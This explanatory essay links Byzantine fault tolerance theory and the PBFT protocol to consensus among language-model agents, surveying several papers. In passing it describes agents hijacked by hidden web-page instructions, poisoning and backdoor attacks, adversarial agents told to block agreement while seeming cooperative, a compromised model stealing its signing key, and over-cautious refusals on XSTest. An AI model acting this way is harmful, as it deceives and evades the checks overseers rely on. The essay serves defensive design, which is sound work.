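# What Byzantine fault tolerance and peer-to-peer reputation systems teach about faulty language-model agents

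## What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a common decision and keep working while some members misbehave in any way. A misbehaving member may stop, send nonsense, collude with others, or give different peers contradictory information. Researchers at SRI International in California encountered the problem in the late 1970s while developing a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. Peer-to-peer reputation systems, which came out of file-sharing networks about twenty years later, address the related problem of deciding which strangers to trust based on their past behaviour. Both problems also arise in groups of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to read messages, decide and reply, often with tools.

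Suppose four agents review a change to a company's software and must agree on whether to merge or reject it. One of them may be faulty, perhaps because it has crashed or because it has read a web page with hidden instructions and now follows them. The others do not know which agent is faulty, or whether any is, but they still need a procedure that brings them to the same answer.

Agents are bad at reaching agreement through discussion alone, at least with small models. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of four, eight and sixteen agents an easy task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds of open messages to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. With no faulty agent present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus, and most failures were timeouts.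 Mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Qwen3-14B did much better than Qwen3-8B (67.4% against 15.8%), and neither is close to the strongest model available, so the exact rates should not carry much weight. It matters more that the agents had no algorithm and improvised each round after reading a summary of the proposals. Ordinary programs can easily solve the fault-free version of the problem. Each program sends a number to all the others, and they all apply the same rule, such as taking the lowest. The problem becomes difficult when a member lies, and classical theory has exact results for that case.

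### Faults and promises

The mildest failure that matters here is a crash fault, in which a participant stops and sends nothing more. A Byzantine fault is arbitrary misbehaviour, including crashing, lying, colluding and equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different participants. Schneider pointed out in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) that allowing for Byzantine faults means assuming as little as possible about what a failed component does. This makes the model attractive for agents, because it requires only a bound on the number of bad agents, whether they are broken, hijacked or malicious. Let n be the number of participants and f the assumed maximum number of Byzantine participants. If more than f participants fail, the guarantees lapse.

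Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, posed the problem for n isolated processors that each hold a private value, such as a clock reading, and can only exchange messages in pairs. They asked for a procedure that gives every non-faulty processor the same list of n values, one for each processor, with the true value for each non-faulty one. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same in every non-faulty processor's list. The procedure does not have to identify the faulty processors. Once the lists match, each non-faulty processor applies the same rule, such as a majority or an average, to its own copy and gets the same result.

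Lamport later recalled that before that paper, people generally believed three processors could tolerate one fault. The designers of the aircraft computer had expected simple majority voting to be enough.

Two years on, the same authors retold the problem as a story, because the fame of another puzzle, Dijkstra's dining philosophers, had taught Lamport how much attention a story attracts. (The generals were Albanian until a colleague observed that some Albanians live outside Albania.) In Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the divisions of an army surround a city, their generals communicate by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. It is enough to study one commander sending one order to his lieutenants, since each general can take a turn as commander and announce his own vote. Two conditions must hold:

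- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The requirement that loyal lieutenants obey the same order is agreement, which means that no two non-faulty participants decide differently. The requirement about a loyal commander is a form of validity, a condition on which values the group may decide on. Without validity, a group could satisfy agreement by always answering "reject". Validity conditions differ between protocols. Berdoz and colleagues, for instance, required the final number to be one that some honest agent started with. The remaining property is liveness, which requires the group to eventually reach a decision, because a group that never decides would also satisfy agreement.

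These guarantees do not make the decision a good one, as Lamport and colleagues knew. They also wanted to prevent a few traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they declined to define a bad plan. They argued instead that traitors can tip a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This argument assumes that attacking is acceptable when most loyal generals want to attack, which is reasonable if the generals have sound judgment. But a protocol that only counts votes cannot check whether the chosen action is correct, which is a separate property called semantic validity.

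### Three generals and one traitor

In one example, a commander and two lieutenants exchange unsigned messages, so a traitor can claim to have heard anything. Each lieutenant receives an order from the commander, then asks the other what order he received.

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". Since the commander is loyal, validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.
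2. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to retreat. Lieutenant 1 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was "attack". Validity requires Lieutenant 2 to retreat.
3. The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and both lieutenants truthfully report what they heard.

In situation 3, Lieutenant 1 has an order to attack and a report of "retreat", just as in situation 1. He cannot tell the two situations apart, so any rule he follows must give the same result in both, and in situation 1 that result had to be "attack". Lieutenant 2 has the same messages as in situation 2, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things, so agreement has failed.

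Pease and colleagues proved that agreement remains impossible even with infinitely many rounds of messages, because the traitor can keep lying consistently. Relaxing the goal so that the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other does not help either. Lamport and colleagues showed that a procedure for this would also give exact agreement, with an attack time of one o'clock standing for "attack" and two o'clock for "retreat", so no such procedure can exist for three generals.

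Because three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, n generals can tolerate f traitors only if n exceeds 3f. Suppose a procedure let 3f or fewer generals tolerate f traitors. Three generals could simulate it, each playing at most f of the parts. A single traitor among the three would control at most f parts, which the procedure tolerates by assumption. The three generals would then tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

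The authors warned readers to distrust informal arguments of this sort, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The formal proof is in the 1980 paper. It splits n ≤ 3f processors into groups A, B and C of at most f members each and sets up three histories. In history α, group B is faulty and the members of C hold the value v. In history β, group A is faulty and the members of C hold a different value v′. In history σ, group C is faulty and behaves towards A as in α and towards B as in β. Write F for the rule by which a processor infers C's value from everything it has received. Then

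v = F(A's view of α) = F(A's view of σ) = F(B's view of σ) = F(B's view of β) = v′.

Validity gives the first and last equalities, and agreement gives the middle one. The other two hold because A receives the same messages in α and σ, and B receives the same messages in β and σ. But v and v′ differ, so no such rule exists.

Adding a fourth general makes agreement possible despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result, even if he sent them different orders. To tolerate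 f traitors, the procedure is applied recursively and takes f + 1 rounds. The number of messages grows quickly, with seven generals guarding against two traitors exchanging 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages in the last round alone.

### The same bound from counting votes

We can also derive the bound by counting votes, which is closer to how working systems operate. A quorum is a set of q participants, where q is large enough for their joint vote to count as a decision. The danger for the software reviewers is that some see q votes for "merge" while others see q votes for "reject".

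Two quorums of size q, drawn from n members, must share at least 2q − n of them, because otherwise the two together would contain more than n members. A non-faulty member votes once. A Byzantine member can equivocate and vote both ways. If every member of the overlap might be Byzantine, both decisions can go through. To protect agreement, then, the overlap must be larger than f:

2q − n > f.

Liveness pulls in the other direction. Up to f members may stay silent for good, and the rest have to be able to decide without them:

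q ≤ n − f.

Substituting the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, into the overlap condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

| n | f | q = n − f | Smallest overlap, 2q − n | Larger than f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

If at most one of four reviewers is faulty, a decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two reviewers, and at least one of those is non-faulty and votes only once, so two conflicting decisions cannot both pass. If one reviewer never answers, the other three are still enough to decide. If at most two of seven reviewers are faulty, a decision needs five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three reviewers, at least one of whom is non-faulty, and five reviewers remain if two never answer.

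Adding a fifth reviewer does not let the group tolerate any more faulty reviewers, and it raises the quorum to four. A bare majority of three would not be enough, because reviewers 1, 2 and 3 could pass "merge" while 3, 4 and 5 pass "reject" if reviewer 3 voted both ways.

For crash faults, the overlap needs only one member, because no member votes both ways. The condition becomes 2q − n ≥ 1, and the bound drops to n ≥ 2f + 1. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) gives this group size for an earlier protocol that tolerated only crashes. Protection against false messages as well as crashes therefore requires f more machines.

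The n > 3f condition can be generalized by replacing the single number f with a list of the sets of participants that might fail together. *APBFT* (Jonathan, 2025), a master's thesis on quorums, states that suitable quorums exist exactly when no three of those sets cover the whole group. If the list contains every set of f participants, this is n > 3f again. The general form still requires someone to specify in advance which participants might fail together.

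### What signatures and clocks change

The three-generals argument depended on a lieutenant misreporting what the commander had told him. Signatures prevent this if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message without detection, and anyone can check a signature. In situation 3, the lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other, so each has both "attack" and "retreat" with the commander's signature. Both then know that the commander is the traitor, and they apply the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders, so they reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages let a commander's order reach the loyal lieutenants consistently however many traitors there are. A majority vote on results still needs more honest voters than dishonest ones, and Lamport gives 2f + 1 as sufficient with signatures.

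A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is true. If an agent follows instructions from a malicious web page, its votes will still carry valid signatures.

Many systems that use signatures still run on 3f + 1 machines because they cannot rely on message timing. The generals' procedures require every participant to detect missing messages, which takes a known limit on delivery time and roughly synchronized clocks. On the internet, nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one. A participant that has collected n − f votes cannot safely wait for more, because the remaining participants may never answer. But those participants may be honest and slow, in which case f of the collected votes may come from Byzantine participants. The quorum count already allows for this worst case, and signatures do not lower it, because a Byzantine participant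 can sign two contradictory votes.

If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash. The usual compromise is to assume partial synchrony. As Jonathan defines it, messages may take any length of time until some unknown moment, after which every message arrives within a fixed but unknown delay. A designer can then ensure that agreement always holds and that liveness holds once delays are bounded.

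### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, PBFT, that makes this compromise and is fast enough for practical use. Earlier designs were too slow or relied on delivery deadlines for correctness. An attacker could exploit those deadlines by delaying honest machines until the others expelled them. PBFT keeps its answers consistent however slow the network is, and needs messages to arrive in reasonable time only for liveness.

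The service runs on n = 3f + 1 machines, or replicas. One of them is the primary, which puts incoming requests in order, and the others are backups. When a client sends a request, the replicas go through three phases.

1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the proposal to the backups. A backup accepts it only if the signatures check out and it has not already accepted a different request under the same number from this primary.
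2. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas so. A replica counts the request as prepared once it holds the proposal and 2f matching prepare messages from different backups.
3. **Commit.** Each replica with a prepared request announces this to the rest. When a replica has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, its own included, it carries out the request, after all those with lower numbers, and sends the result to the client.

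The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be non-faulty. With four replicas (f = 1), the protocol requires two prepare messages from backups, three commits and two matching replies. With seven (f = 2), it requires four, five and three.

The prepare phase applies the quorum argument to a primary that equivocates by giving two requests the same number. For both to pass, each request would need 2f + 1 supporters. Any two sets of that size share at least f + 1 replicas, so at least one non-faulty replica would have to support both requests, which non-faulty replicas don't do.

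The commit phase is needed because the primary can fail. If the primary stalls, the replicas replace it with the next in line, and the new primary must not assign a different request to a sequence number under which a replica has already executed one. Of the 2f + 1 replicas that sent commits for the executed request, at least f + 1 are non-faulty and have a record that it was prepared. Any 2f + 1 replicas that take part in the changeover must include at least one of these, because f + 1 and 2f + 1 add up to more than the total of 3f + 1 replicas.

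The protocol had a modest effect on speed in tests. Castro and Liskov ran a network file system on top of it and found it 3% slower than the ordinary version on a single machine. In a longer 2002 article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, they reported results between 2% faster and 24% slower, with four and seven replicas. They added that replication brings little benefit when the replicas' failures are strongly correlated.

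They also acknowledged that no quorum can stop a client with permission to write to a shared file from filling it with garbage. The replicas will then store the same garbage in the same order. Access controls can only limit which clients are able to do this.

### State machine replication and its premise

PBFT is one case of a general method called state machine replication, which runs copies of a program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed. Schneider reduced the method to two requirements: every non-faulty replica receives every request, and they all process the requests in the same order. If the non-faulty replicas also start in the same state, they go through the same steps and produce the same outputs. A majority vote then gives the correct output as long as the non-faulty replicas outnumber the faulty ones.

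The consensus protocol settles only what the replicas work on and in what order. The rest of the guarantee depends on the program they run. Lamport and colleagues wrote that majority voting makes a system reliable on the assumption that all non-faulty processors produce the same output. They added that if an input device supplies a meaningless reading, a protocol can only ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless reading.

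Requiring all healthy copies to produce the same output is strict even for ordinary software. Schneider gives the example of a controller that repeatedly reads a sensor and uses the reading to adjust a valve or motor. Two healthy copies running at slightly different speeds read the sensor at different moments and send different commands, so the controller fails this requirement. His solution is to move the sensor reading outside the replicated program and give every copy the same value. An agent that runs a web search partway through its task has the same problem, which could be solved in the same way by running the search once and giving every agent the same results.

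That remedy does not work for the language model itself, which commonly draws its words at random from a probability distribution. Two agents with identical inputs may give different answers, or the same answer in different words, and a PBFT client waiting for f + 1 identical replies would treat both cases as disagreement. Engineers had to deal with non-deterministic programs long before language models. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) distinguishes three models for replicating such programs when some replicas are faulty. Designers can often make matching replies possible, for instance by having the agents vote on "merge" or "reject" instead of on free text.

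Correctness is harder to ensure. In the classical setting, it follows almost directly from the definition of a fault, because a component counts as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. A replica that adds up a bank balance wrongly is therefore faulty and counts towards f. But no such specification exists for judging whether a software change is safe. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several agents that review a request to give a service account write access to a live system. Each agent authenticates itself, reads the same evidence, votes once, signs its vote and answers in time. A quorum approves the change, which then breaks the isolation the system was supposed to maintain.

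Agents like these are compliant, meaning that they follow the protocol whether or not their answers are right. The theorems would still hold if we counted every agent that judges wrongly as Byzantine, but f would then have to cover mistaken reviewers as well as traitors, and no protocol message shows which reviewers are mistaken. The classical results avoid this difficulty by assuming that every non-faulty replica computes the same correct result from the same input. Language-model agents do not meet that assumption, because they may answer differently given identical evidence, and even compliant ones may be wrong.

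## The case for putting agents inside a classical consensus protocol

Agents that answer the same question differently can still take part in a classical protocol, as long as the protocol runs outside the language model. Each agent then has two parts. The model reads the evidence and produces a judgment, such as "merge" or "reject". The wrapper, an ordinary program around the model, signs the judgment, sends it to the other agents, checks their signatures and counts the votes to determine whether a quorum exists. The classical theorems apply to the wrappers, which are deterministic programs of the kind Lamport and his colleagues assumed.

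deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, make the general case for this. They argue that every method of making a single model safe has gaps. Attackers can get around a model's trained refusals by hiding instructions in its input, for example, and mathematical verification gives only statistical assurances for large models. They therefore assume that any one model may fail or deceive, and have 3f + 1 of them vote on the same input. The system isolates these modules, so that a faulty one can influence the rest only through its vote. If the others keep outvoting a module, the system restarts or replaces it.

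One precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers worked in parallel and voted out any computer that disagreed. All four ran the same software, so engineers added a fifth computer with independently written software in case a bug affected all four. For the same reason, deVadoss and Artzt want modules with different architectures and training data, ideally from different vendors.

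Tolerating a single fault this way takes four modules and about four times the computation of one, and each decision has to wait for several rounds of messages. All four modules also receive the same personal data, which deVadoss and Artzt think conflicts with the data-minimization principle in European privacy law. In an example with five modules and one possible fault, they would let the system act on three or four approvals, but five modules need a quorum of four.

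### What carries over when code runs the protocol

If fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine, a protocol like PBFT gives a group of agents the same guarantees as any other group of programs:

- Nobody can change an agent's vote on the way or vote in another agent's name, because the wrappers reject messages without a valid signature.
- An agent that equivocates leaves two contradictory signed messages that prove the fault, and quorums prevent conflicting decisions even if nobody compares those messages.
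- All non-faulty agents build up the same log of decisions in the same order. An agent that restarts can catch up from the log, and an auditor can use the signed votes to see who supported what.
- The group still reaches a decision if f members stay silent or lie, provided that messages eventually arrive in reasonable time.

None of this depends on how the models work or how capable they are.

The wrapper can also make some faults milder. Suppose a malicious web page takes control of one reviewer's model. If the signing key sits in the wrapper, where the model cannot reach it, the hijacked model can change only the content of its single vote. It cannot equivocate, because the wrapper sends the same vote to everyone. An agent with full access to its own machine might steal the key, and the group would then face a full Byzantine fault.

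Liveness depends on what the agents vote about. A PBFT backup accepts any properly formed proposal, whatever its merits. If agents approve only the proposals they agree with, honest disagreement can block a decision. When two of four reviewers favor merging and two favor rejecting, neither side has the three votes it needs, and replacing the leader doesn't help unless someone changes their mind.

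A designer can avoid this by running the protocol on the votes themselves. The wrappers first agree on a list of everyone's votes, much as the processors in Pease and colleagues' paper agreed on a list of clock readings. Each wrapper then applies the same rule to the list, such as "merge if at least three agents say merge, and otherwise reject". This rule gives a result for every list, including an evenly split one.

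### A leader proposes and the others vote

*BlockAgents* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early system along these lines. It records results on a blockchain, a shared log in which each new block of entries contains a fingerprint of the previous block, making later tampering easy to detect. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes how the system works. Worker agents propose answers and evaluator agents judge them. The first evaluator to assemble a valid block of assessments becomes the leader, and the other evaluators debate that block over several rounds until a majority accepts it. If no majority forms within the allowed number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader.

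*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that with BlockAgents, poisoning attacks reduced accuracy by less than 3% and backdoor attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. But the models still reached agreement partly through debate.

Luo and colleagues' own design replaces the debate with two rounds of voting. It also drops the rule of one vote per agent, since some models answer better than others and some may be malicious. Leader i gives model j the weight

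W(i, j) = αA(i, j) + βB(i, j), with α + β = 1.

Here A is model j's share of the group's total score for answer quality, and B is its share of the total score for trustworthiness. If α and β are equal, a model with 15% of the quality score and 5% of the trust score has a weight of 0.10. The models' weights add up to 1. A preliminary step selects a small set of trusted, fast-responding models, and only these vote.

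1. The model that receives the user's question becomes the leader. It writes an answer and sends it to the other voters, the followers, along with the question.
2. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it thinks its own answer is better and 1 otherwise, and returns the vote with its answer.
3. If the votes of 1, including the leader's own, carry more than two thirds of the weight, the leader combines them into a threshold signature. This is a single signature that only a large enough group can produce together, and the leader sends it to the followers as proof of their approval.
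4. The followers check the proof and confirm. Once the confirmations also carry two thirds of the weight, the leader adds a fingerprint of the answer to its log. It can then rescore the followers and adjust their weights for the next round.

Followers communicate only with the leader, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of voters, whereas in PBFT it grows with the square of that number.

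With weighted votes, the fault bound depends on the Byzantine agents' share of the weight rather than their number. Two groups that each hold more than two thirds of the weight must share more than one third of it, so conflicting decisions cannot both pass if the Byzantine agents hold at most a third. Even in a group of ten, a single highly rated model with 0.4 of the total weight could break this guarantee if it turned malicious. The safety proof in the paper does not cover this case, because it counts faulty nodes as if every node had the same weight.

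The leader also sets the weights, so a malicious leader could inflate those of its accomplices. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues object more broadly that adversaries can manipulate leader-based coordination.

Honest disagreement can also block this protocol. If five voters with equal weights rank their five answers in the same order, without ties, a leader with the third-best answer gets only its own vote and those of the two voters with worse answers. That is three fifths of the weight, too little for the round to succeed, even though everyone is honest and judges correctly. Only a leader with one of the two best answers can succeed.

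Luo and colleagues tested the protocol mostly in simulation. They measured security as the probability that a leader's answer wins two thirds of the weight when each follower approves it independently with probability p. At p = 0.9, the protocols they compared it with, including PBFT, already succeeded more than 98% of the time, and theirs improved on this by 1.2%. Its latency was also 27% to 83% lower across the scenarios. But the security measure counts how often answers pass, whether they are good or bad. An approval rate of 0.9 is also generous, because followers who rank the answers alike would approve a randomly chosen leader's answer only about half the time. The trust scores came from assumed probability distributions, not from the behavior of any real model.

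They also had 15 volunteers rate the answers. Satisfaction was 20.5% higher than with a single model picked at random, and 8.8% higher than with several models working together without the protocol. In a separate test, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi read 20 descriptions of traffic accidents and wrote instructions for avoiding a collision. The instructions chosen by consensus scored 92.25 out of 100 on average, while the individual models averaged between 86 and 88. This is some evidence that models can pick out the better answers among their peers' work. The accident test shows little about tolerance of Byzantine faults, since none of the four models was malicious.

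### Scoring answers without a leader

Jo and Park have two complaints about leaders. Several bad leaders in a row can delay a decision for a long time, which matters more when each attempt requires slow calls to language models. A mediocre leader can also win. If seven agents have answers of different quality and the one with the fourth-best answer leads, its own vote and those of the three agents with worse answers make a majority, so the group never considers the three better answers.

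Their system, DecentLLMs, has no leader and works in three phases:

1. Worker agents answer the user's question independently and send their answers to a separate group of evaluator agents.
2. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: contradiction of known facts, invention of facts, failure to follow the instructions, departure from the context, and faulty logic. A higher score is better, and the five scores form a vector.
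3. The evaluators exchange their score vectors. For each answer, every evaluator combines the vectors into one robust score, and all of them return the answer with the highest score.

Workers and evaluators send their messages through a reliable broadcast protocol, which prevents a sender from getting honest evaluators to accept different versions of the same message. The honest evaluators therefore have the same answers and scores, apply the same formula and get the same winner, even if their models disagreed strongly about the answers. Nobody has to approve the winner, so honest disagreement cannot block a decision.

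The formula is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a given set of points. For score vectors x₁, …, xₙ, it is the vector z that minimizes

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖,

where ‖z − x‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between z and x.

When each score is a single number, this is the median. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 84 and 90 out of 100, and two dishonest ones give it 0. The mean is 50.8, but the median is 80. If the scale allowed negative scores, the dishonest evaluators could lower the mean as far as they liked, while the median would stay at 80. Each score has the same influence on the median however far away it is, so a minority cannot gain influence by giving more extreme scores.

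The protection is weaker when honest evaluators disagree. If the honest scores are 30, 60 and 90, two dishonest evaluators can lower the median to 30 by both scoring 0, or raise it to 90 by both scoring 100. They can move the median anywhere within the range of honest scores, which here covers most of the scale.

The same applies to vectors. Suppose n − f honest vectors all lie within distance r of some point c, and the geometric median z lies at distance d from c. Compared with c, z is farther from each honest vector by at least d − 2r, and closer to each dishonest vector by at most d. Since z has the smallest total distance, the increases cannot outweigh the decreases:

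(n − f)(d − 2r) ≤ fd, so d ≤ 2r(n − f)/(n − 2f) whenever f < n/2.

The median therefore stays within a bounded distance of the honest scores as long as the dishonest evaluators are a minority. But the bound grows with r, the spread of the honest scores, and it grows quickly as the dishonest evaluators approach half of the total. With eight honest evaluators, the bound is about 2.3r for one dishonest evaluator, 8r for six and 16r for seven.

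Jo and Park tested this by adding dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a malicious worker's answer and zero to everyone else's. The system picked a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but picked the malicious answer with seven. Eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest in that case, so a bare honest majority was not enough. The malicious answers were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park acknowledge that if honest evaluators disagreed widely, the system could select better-disguised malicious answers.

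Their results contain signs of such disagreement. In one example with ten answers, eight honest evaluators gave one correct answer total scores from 19 to 100. The winning answer was correct, with a robust score of 88.2, but an incorrect answer came fourth with 83.0.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park estimated that leader-based voting would get 64 with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. They did not run those systems but assumed that the leader always had roughly the worst answer that could still collect enough votes, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of DecentLLMs. The evaluators also included much stronger models than the workers, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and the comparison does not show how many questions one of these models would have got right by itself.

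Reaching consensus took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine. The simulations of the leader-based systems assumed that all the bad leaders came one after another, and the time rose almost in proportion to their number. But 221 seconds is too slow for urgent decisions, such as the one Luo and colleagues use to motivate their protocol, in which cars must react to a pile-up within milliseconds.

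DecentLLMs assumes a known limit on message delays, so it can be designed to require only an honest majority, while PBFT requires more than two thirds of participants to be honest. Jo and Park recommend generous time limits because models vary in how long they take to answer, but correctness still depends on deadlines, a dependence that PBFT avoids.

### Agreement by conversation

Berdoz and colleagues tested the alternative, in which the models reach agreement themselves. In each round of their number game, every agent made a proposal with a short public justification, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

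| Runs with no Byzantine agent | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The drop in larger groups is a bad sign for this approach, because adding members is the classical way to tolerate more faults. A designer who wants agents to watch for traitors also has good reason to mention them, but the warning alone made agreement less likely. Without the warning, the larger model also took about half as long to reach agreement.

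Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. They instructed the Byzantine agents to keep the honest ones from agreeing while appearing cooperative. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most failed runs reached the time limit.

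Conventional programs would have agreed easily here. The Byzantine agents could not equivocate, so every agent saw the same proposals. If all the honest agents had applied a fixed rule to the first round of proposals, such as taking the median, they would have agreed immediately, however many Byzantine agents there were. If the Byzantine agents had been able to equivocate, the honest agents would have needed a Byzantine protocol. A protocol that tolerates Byzantine agents as long as they make up less than a third of the group (f < n/3) would have handled groups with one, two or three of them, but not four out of twelve.

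Code can guarantee agreement in this game, but no fixed rule can guarantee that the agreed number is valid in the strict sense that an honest agent started with it. Suppose nine agents propose nine different numbers and one of the agents is Byzantine. Whichever number the rule picks may have come from the Byzantine agent, since nothing in the messages identifies that agent. A number is safe only if at least f + 1 agents started with it, because at least one of them must then be honest.

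The experiment covers two small models from one family and a single adversarial strategy. Stronger models would probably agree more often, and agents that can equivocate might do more damage. Neither possibility changes the practical lesson much, because even a group of models that agreed 99% of the time would be a worse choice than a few lines of code. Discussion before a vote may still help, since it can bring up evidence that some agents missed, but code should count the votes and determine when to stop.

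### When the group agrees on a falsehood

The main objection to all these designs is that the group can follow the protocol perfectly and still agree on something false. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's own examples, a self-driving car has five modules that judge what is on the road. Four take an object for a harmless plastic bag and one takes it for a person, so the car drives on.

deVadoss and Artzt present this as redundancy working as intended, because they assume the lone module is wrong. If that module is right, the messages, signatures and vote counts are the same, and the car hits a person. They accept that modules with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and they want designers to use consensus alongside other safety measures.

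A different voting threshold can help when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If at most one module is faulty, the car could brake whenever two modules report a person. At least one of the two must be non-faulty, so a faulty module cannot stop the car on its own. But the car would not brake when only one module correctly reports a person. Braking on any single report would fix that, but would also let one faulty module stop the car. The designer can choose which mistake the car makes more often, but no threshold can ensure that the car is right about what is on the road.

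## The case that agents able to judge answers can survive a faulty majority

In the self-driving car example, four modules outvote the one that may have seen a person, because the protocol counts votes without weighing the evidence behind them. Language-model agents can read each other's answers and reasoning, and an agent that recognizes a false answer can reject it no matter how many others support it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim that this ability lets groups survive more faults than the classical bound of n > 3f allows. Most of their tests had six faulty agents out of seven, and some had fourteen out of fifteen.

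The claim started from a pilot experiment in which seven agents answered ten grade-school arithmetic problems, read their neighbors' answers and revised their own over several rounds. One agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the six "malicious" ones ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The group's final answer was right on 70% to 90% of the problems, depending on which agents could talk to each other. Zheng and colleagues represented conventional agents by fixed answers, and groups of these agents failed once more than two or three of the seven were malicious. They concluded that language-model agents are more skeptical of false messages than conventional ones.

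A second task used ten questions from XSTest, a benchmark for over-cautious refusals. The questions, such as how to kill an opponent in a video game, sound dangerous but are harmless, so the right response is to answer them. The group's accuracy on this task ranged from 10% to 90%.

### Copying the most confident neighbor

Zheng and colleagues built on these results with a method called confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). It scores each agent's confidence in its own answer from 0 to 1. In the prompt version, the model outputs this score along with its answer, on a scale from very uncertain to completely certain. In the hidden-layer version, a small separate classifier, or probe, computes the score from the model's internal activity.

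A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, typically 4,096 of them. Zheng and colleagues took the lists from one layer, averaged them over the tokens of the answer, and compressed the average to 256 numbers. If z is the compressed list, the probe computes

C = σ(w · z + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are weights that the probe learns in training. The training examples were answers with a label for correct or incorrect. On test examples, the best probes classified about 85% of arithmetic answers and 93% to 95% of safety answers correctly.

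The group then settles on an answer in two steps:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbors' and adopts the answer of a neighbor with a higher score.
2. The group selects the answer whose supporters have the highest mean confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Suppose one agent answers 35 with confidence 0.95, and six answer 40 with confidence 0.6. In a complete graph, where every agent can talk to every other, all six switch to 35. In a chain, only the confident agent's immediate neighbors switch, but 35 still wins even though fewer agents support it, because their mean confidence is higher.

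The hidden-layer version selected the right answer to every question in every arrangement, with six of seven agents faulty and also with fourteen of fifteen. The prompt version did well on arithmetic, where the group was right on 90% to 100% of the problems with six of seven agents faulty. It did badly on the safety questions, and in three arrangements it did much worse than the pilot, which had used the same models and questions without confidence scores:

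| Who can talk to whom | Safety questions right, pilot | Safety questions right, prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 80% | 30% |
| Layered graph | 90% | 30% |
| Star, stronger agent at the center | 90% | 30% |
| Random graph | 30% | 30% |
| Tree | 30% | 20% |
| Chain | 20% | 40% |
| Star, weaker agent at the center | 10% | 20% |

With ten questions, a difference of 10 percentage points is only one question, so small differences mean little. A fall from 80% to 30% is five questions, which is less likely to be due to chance.

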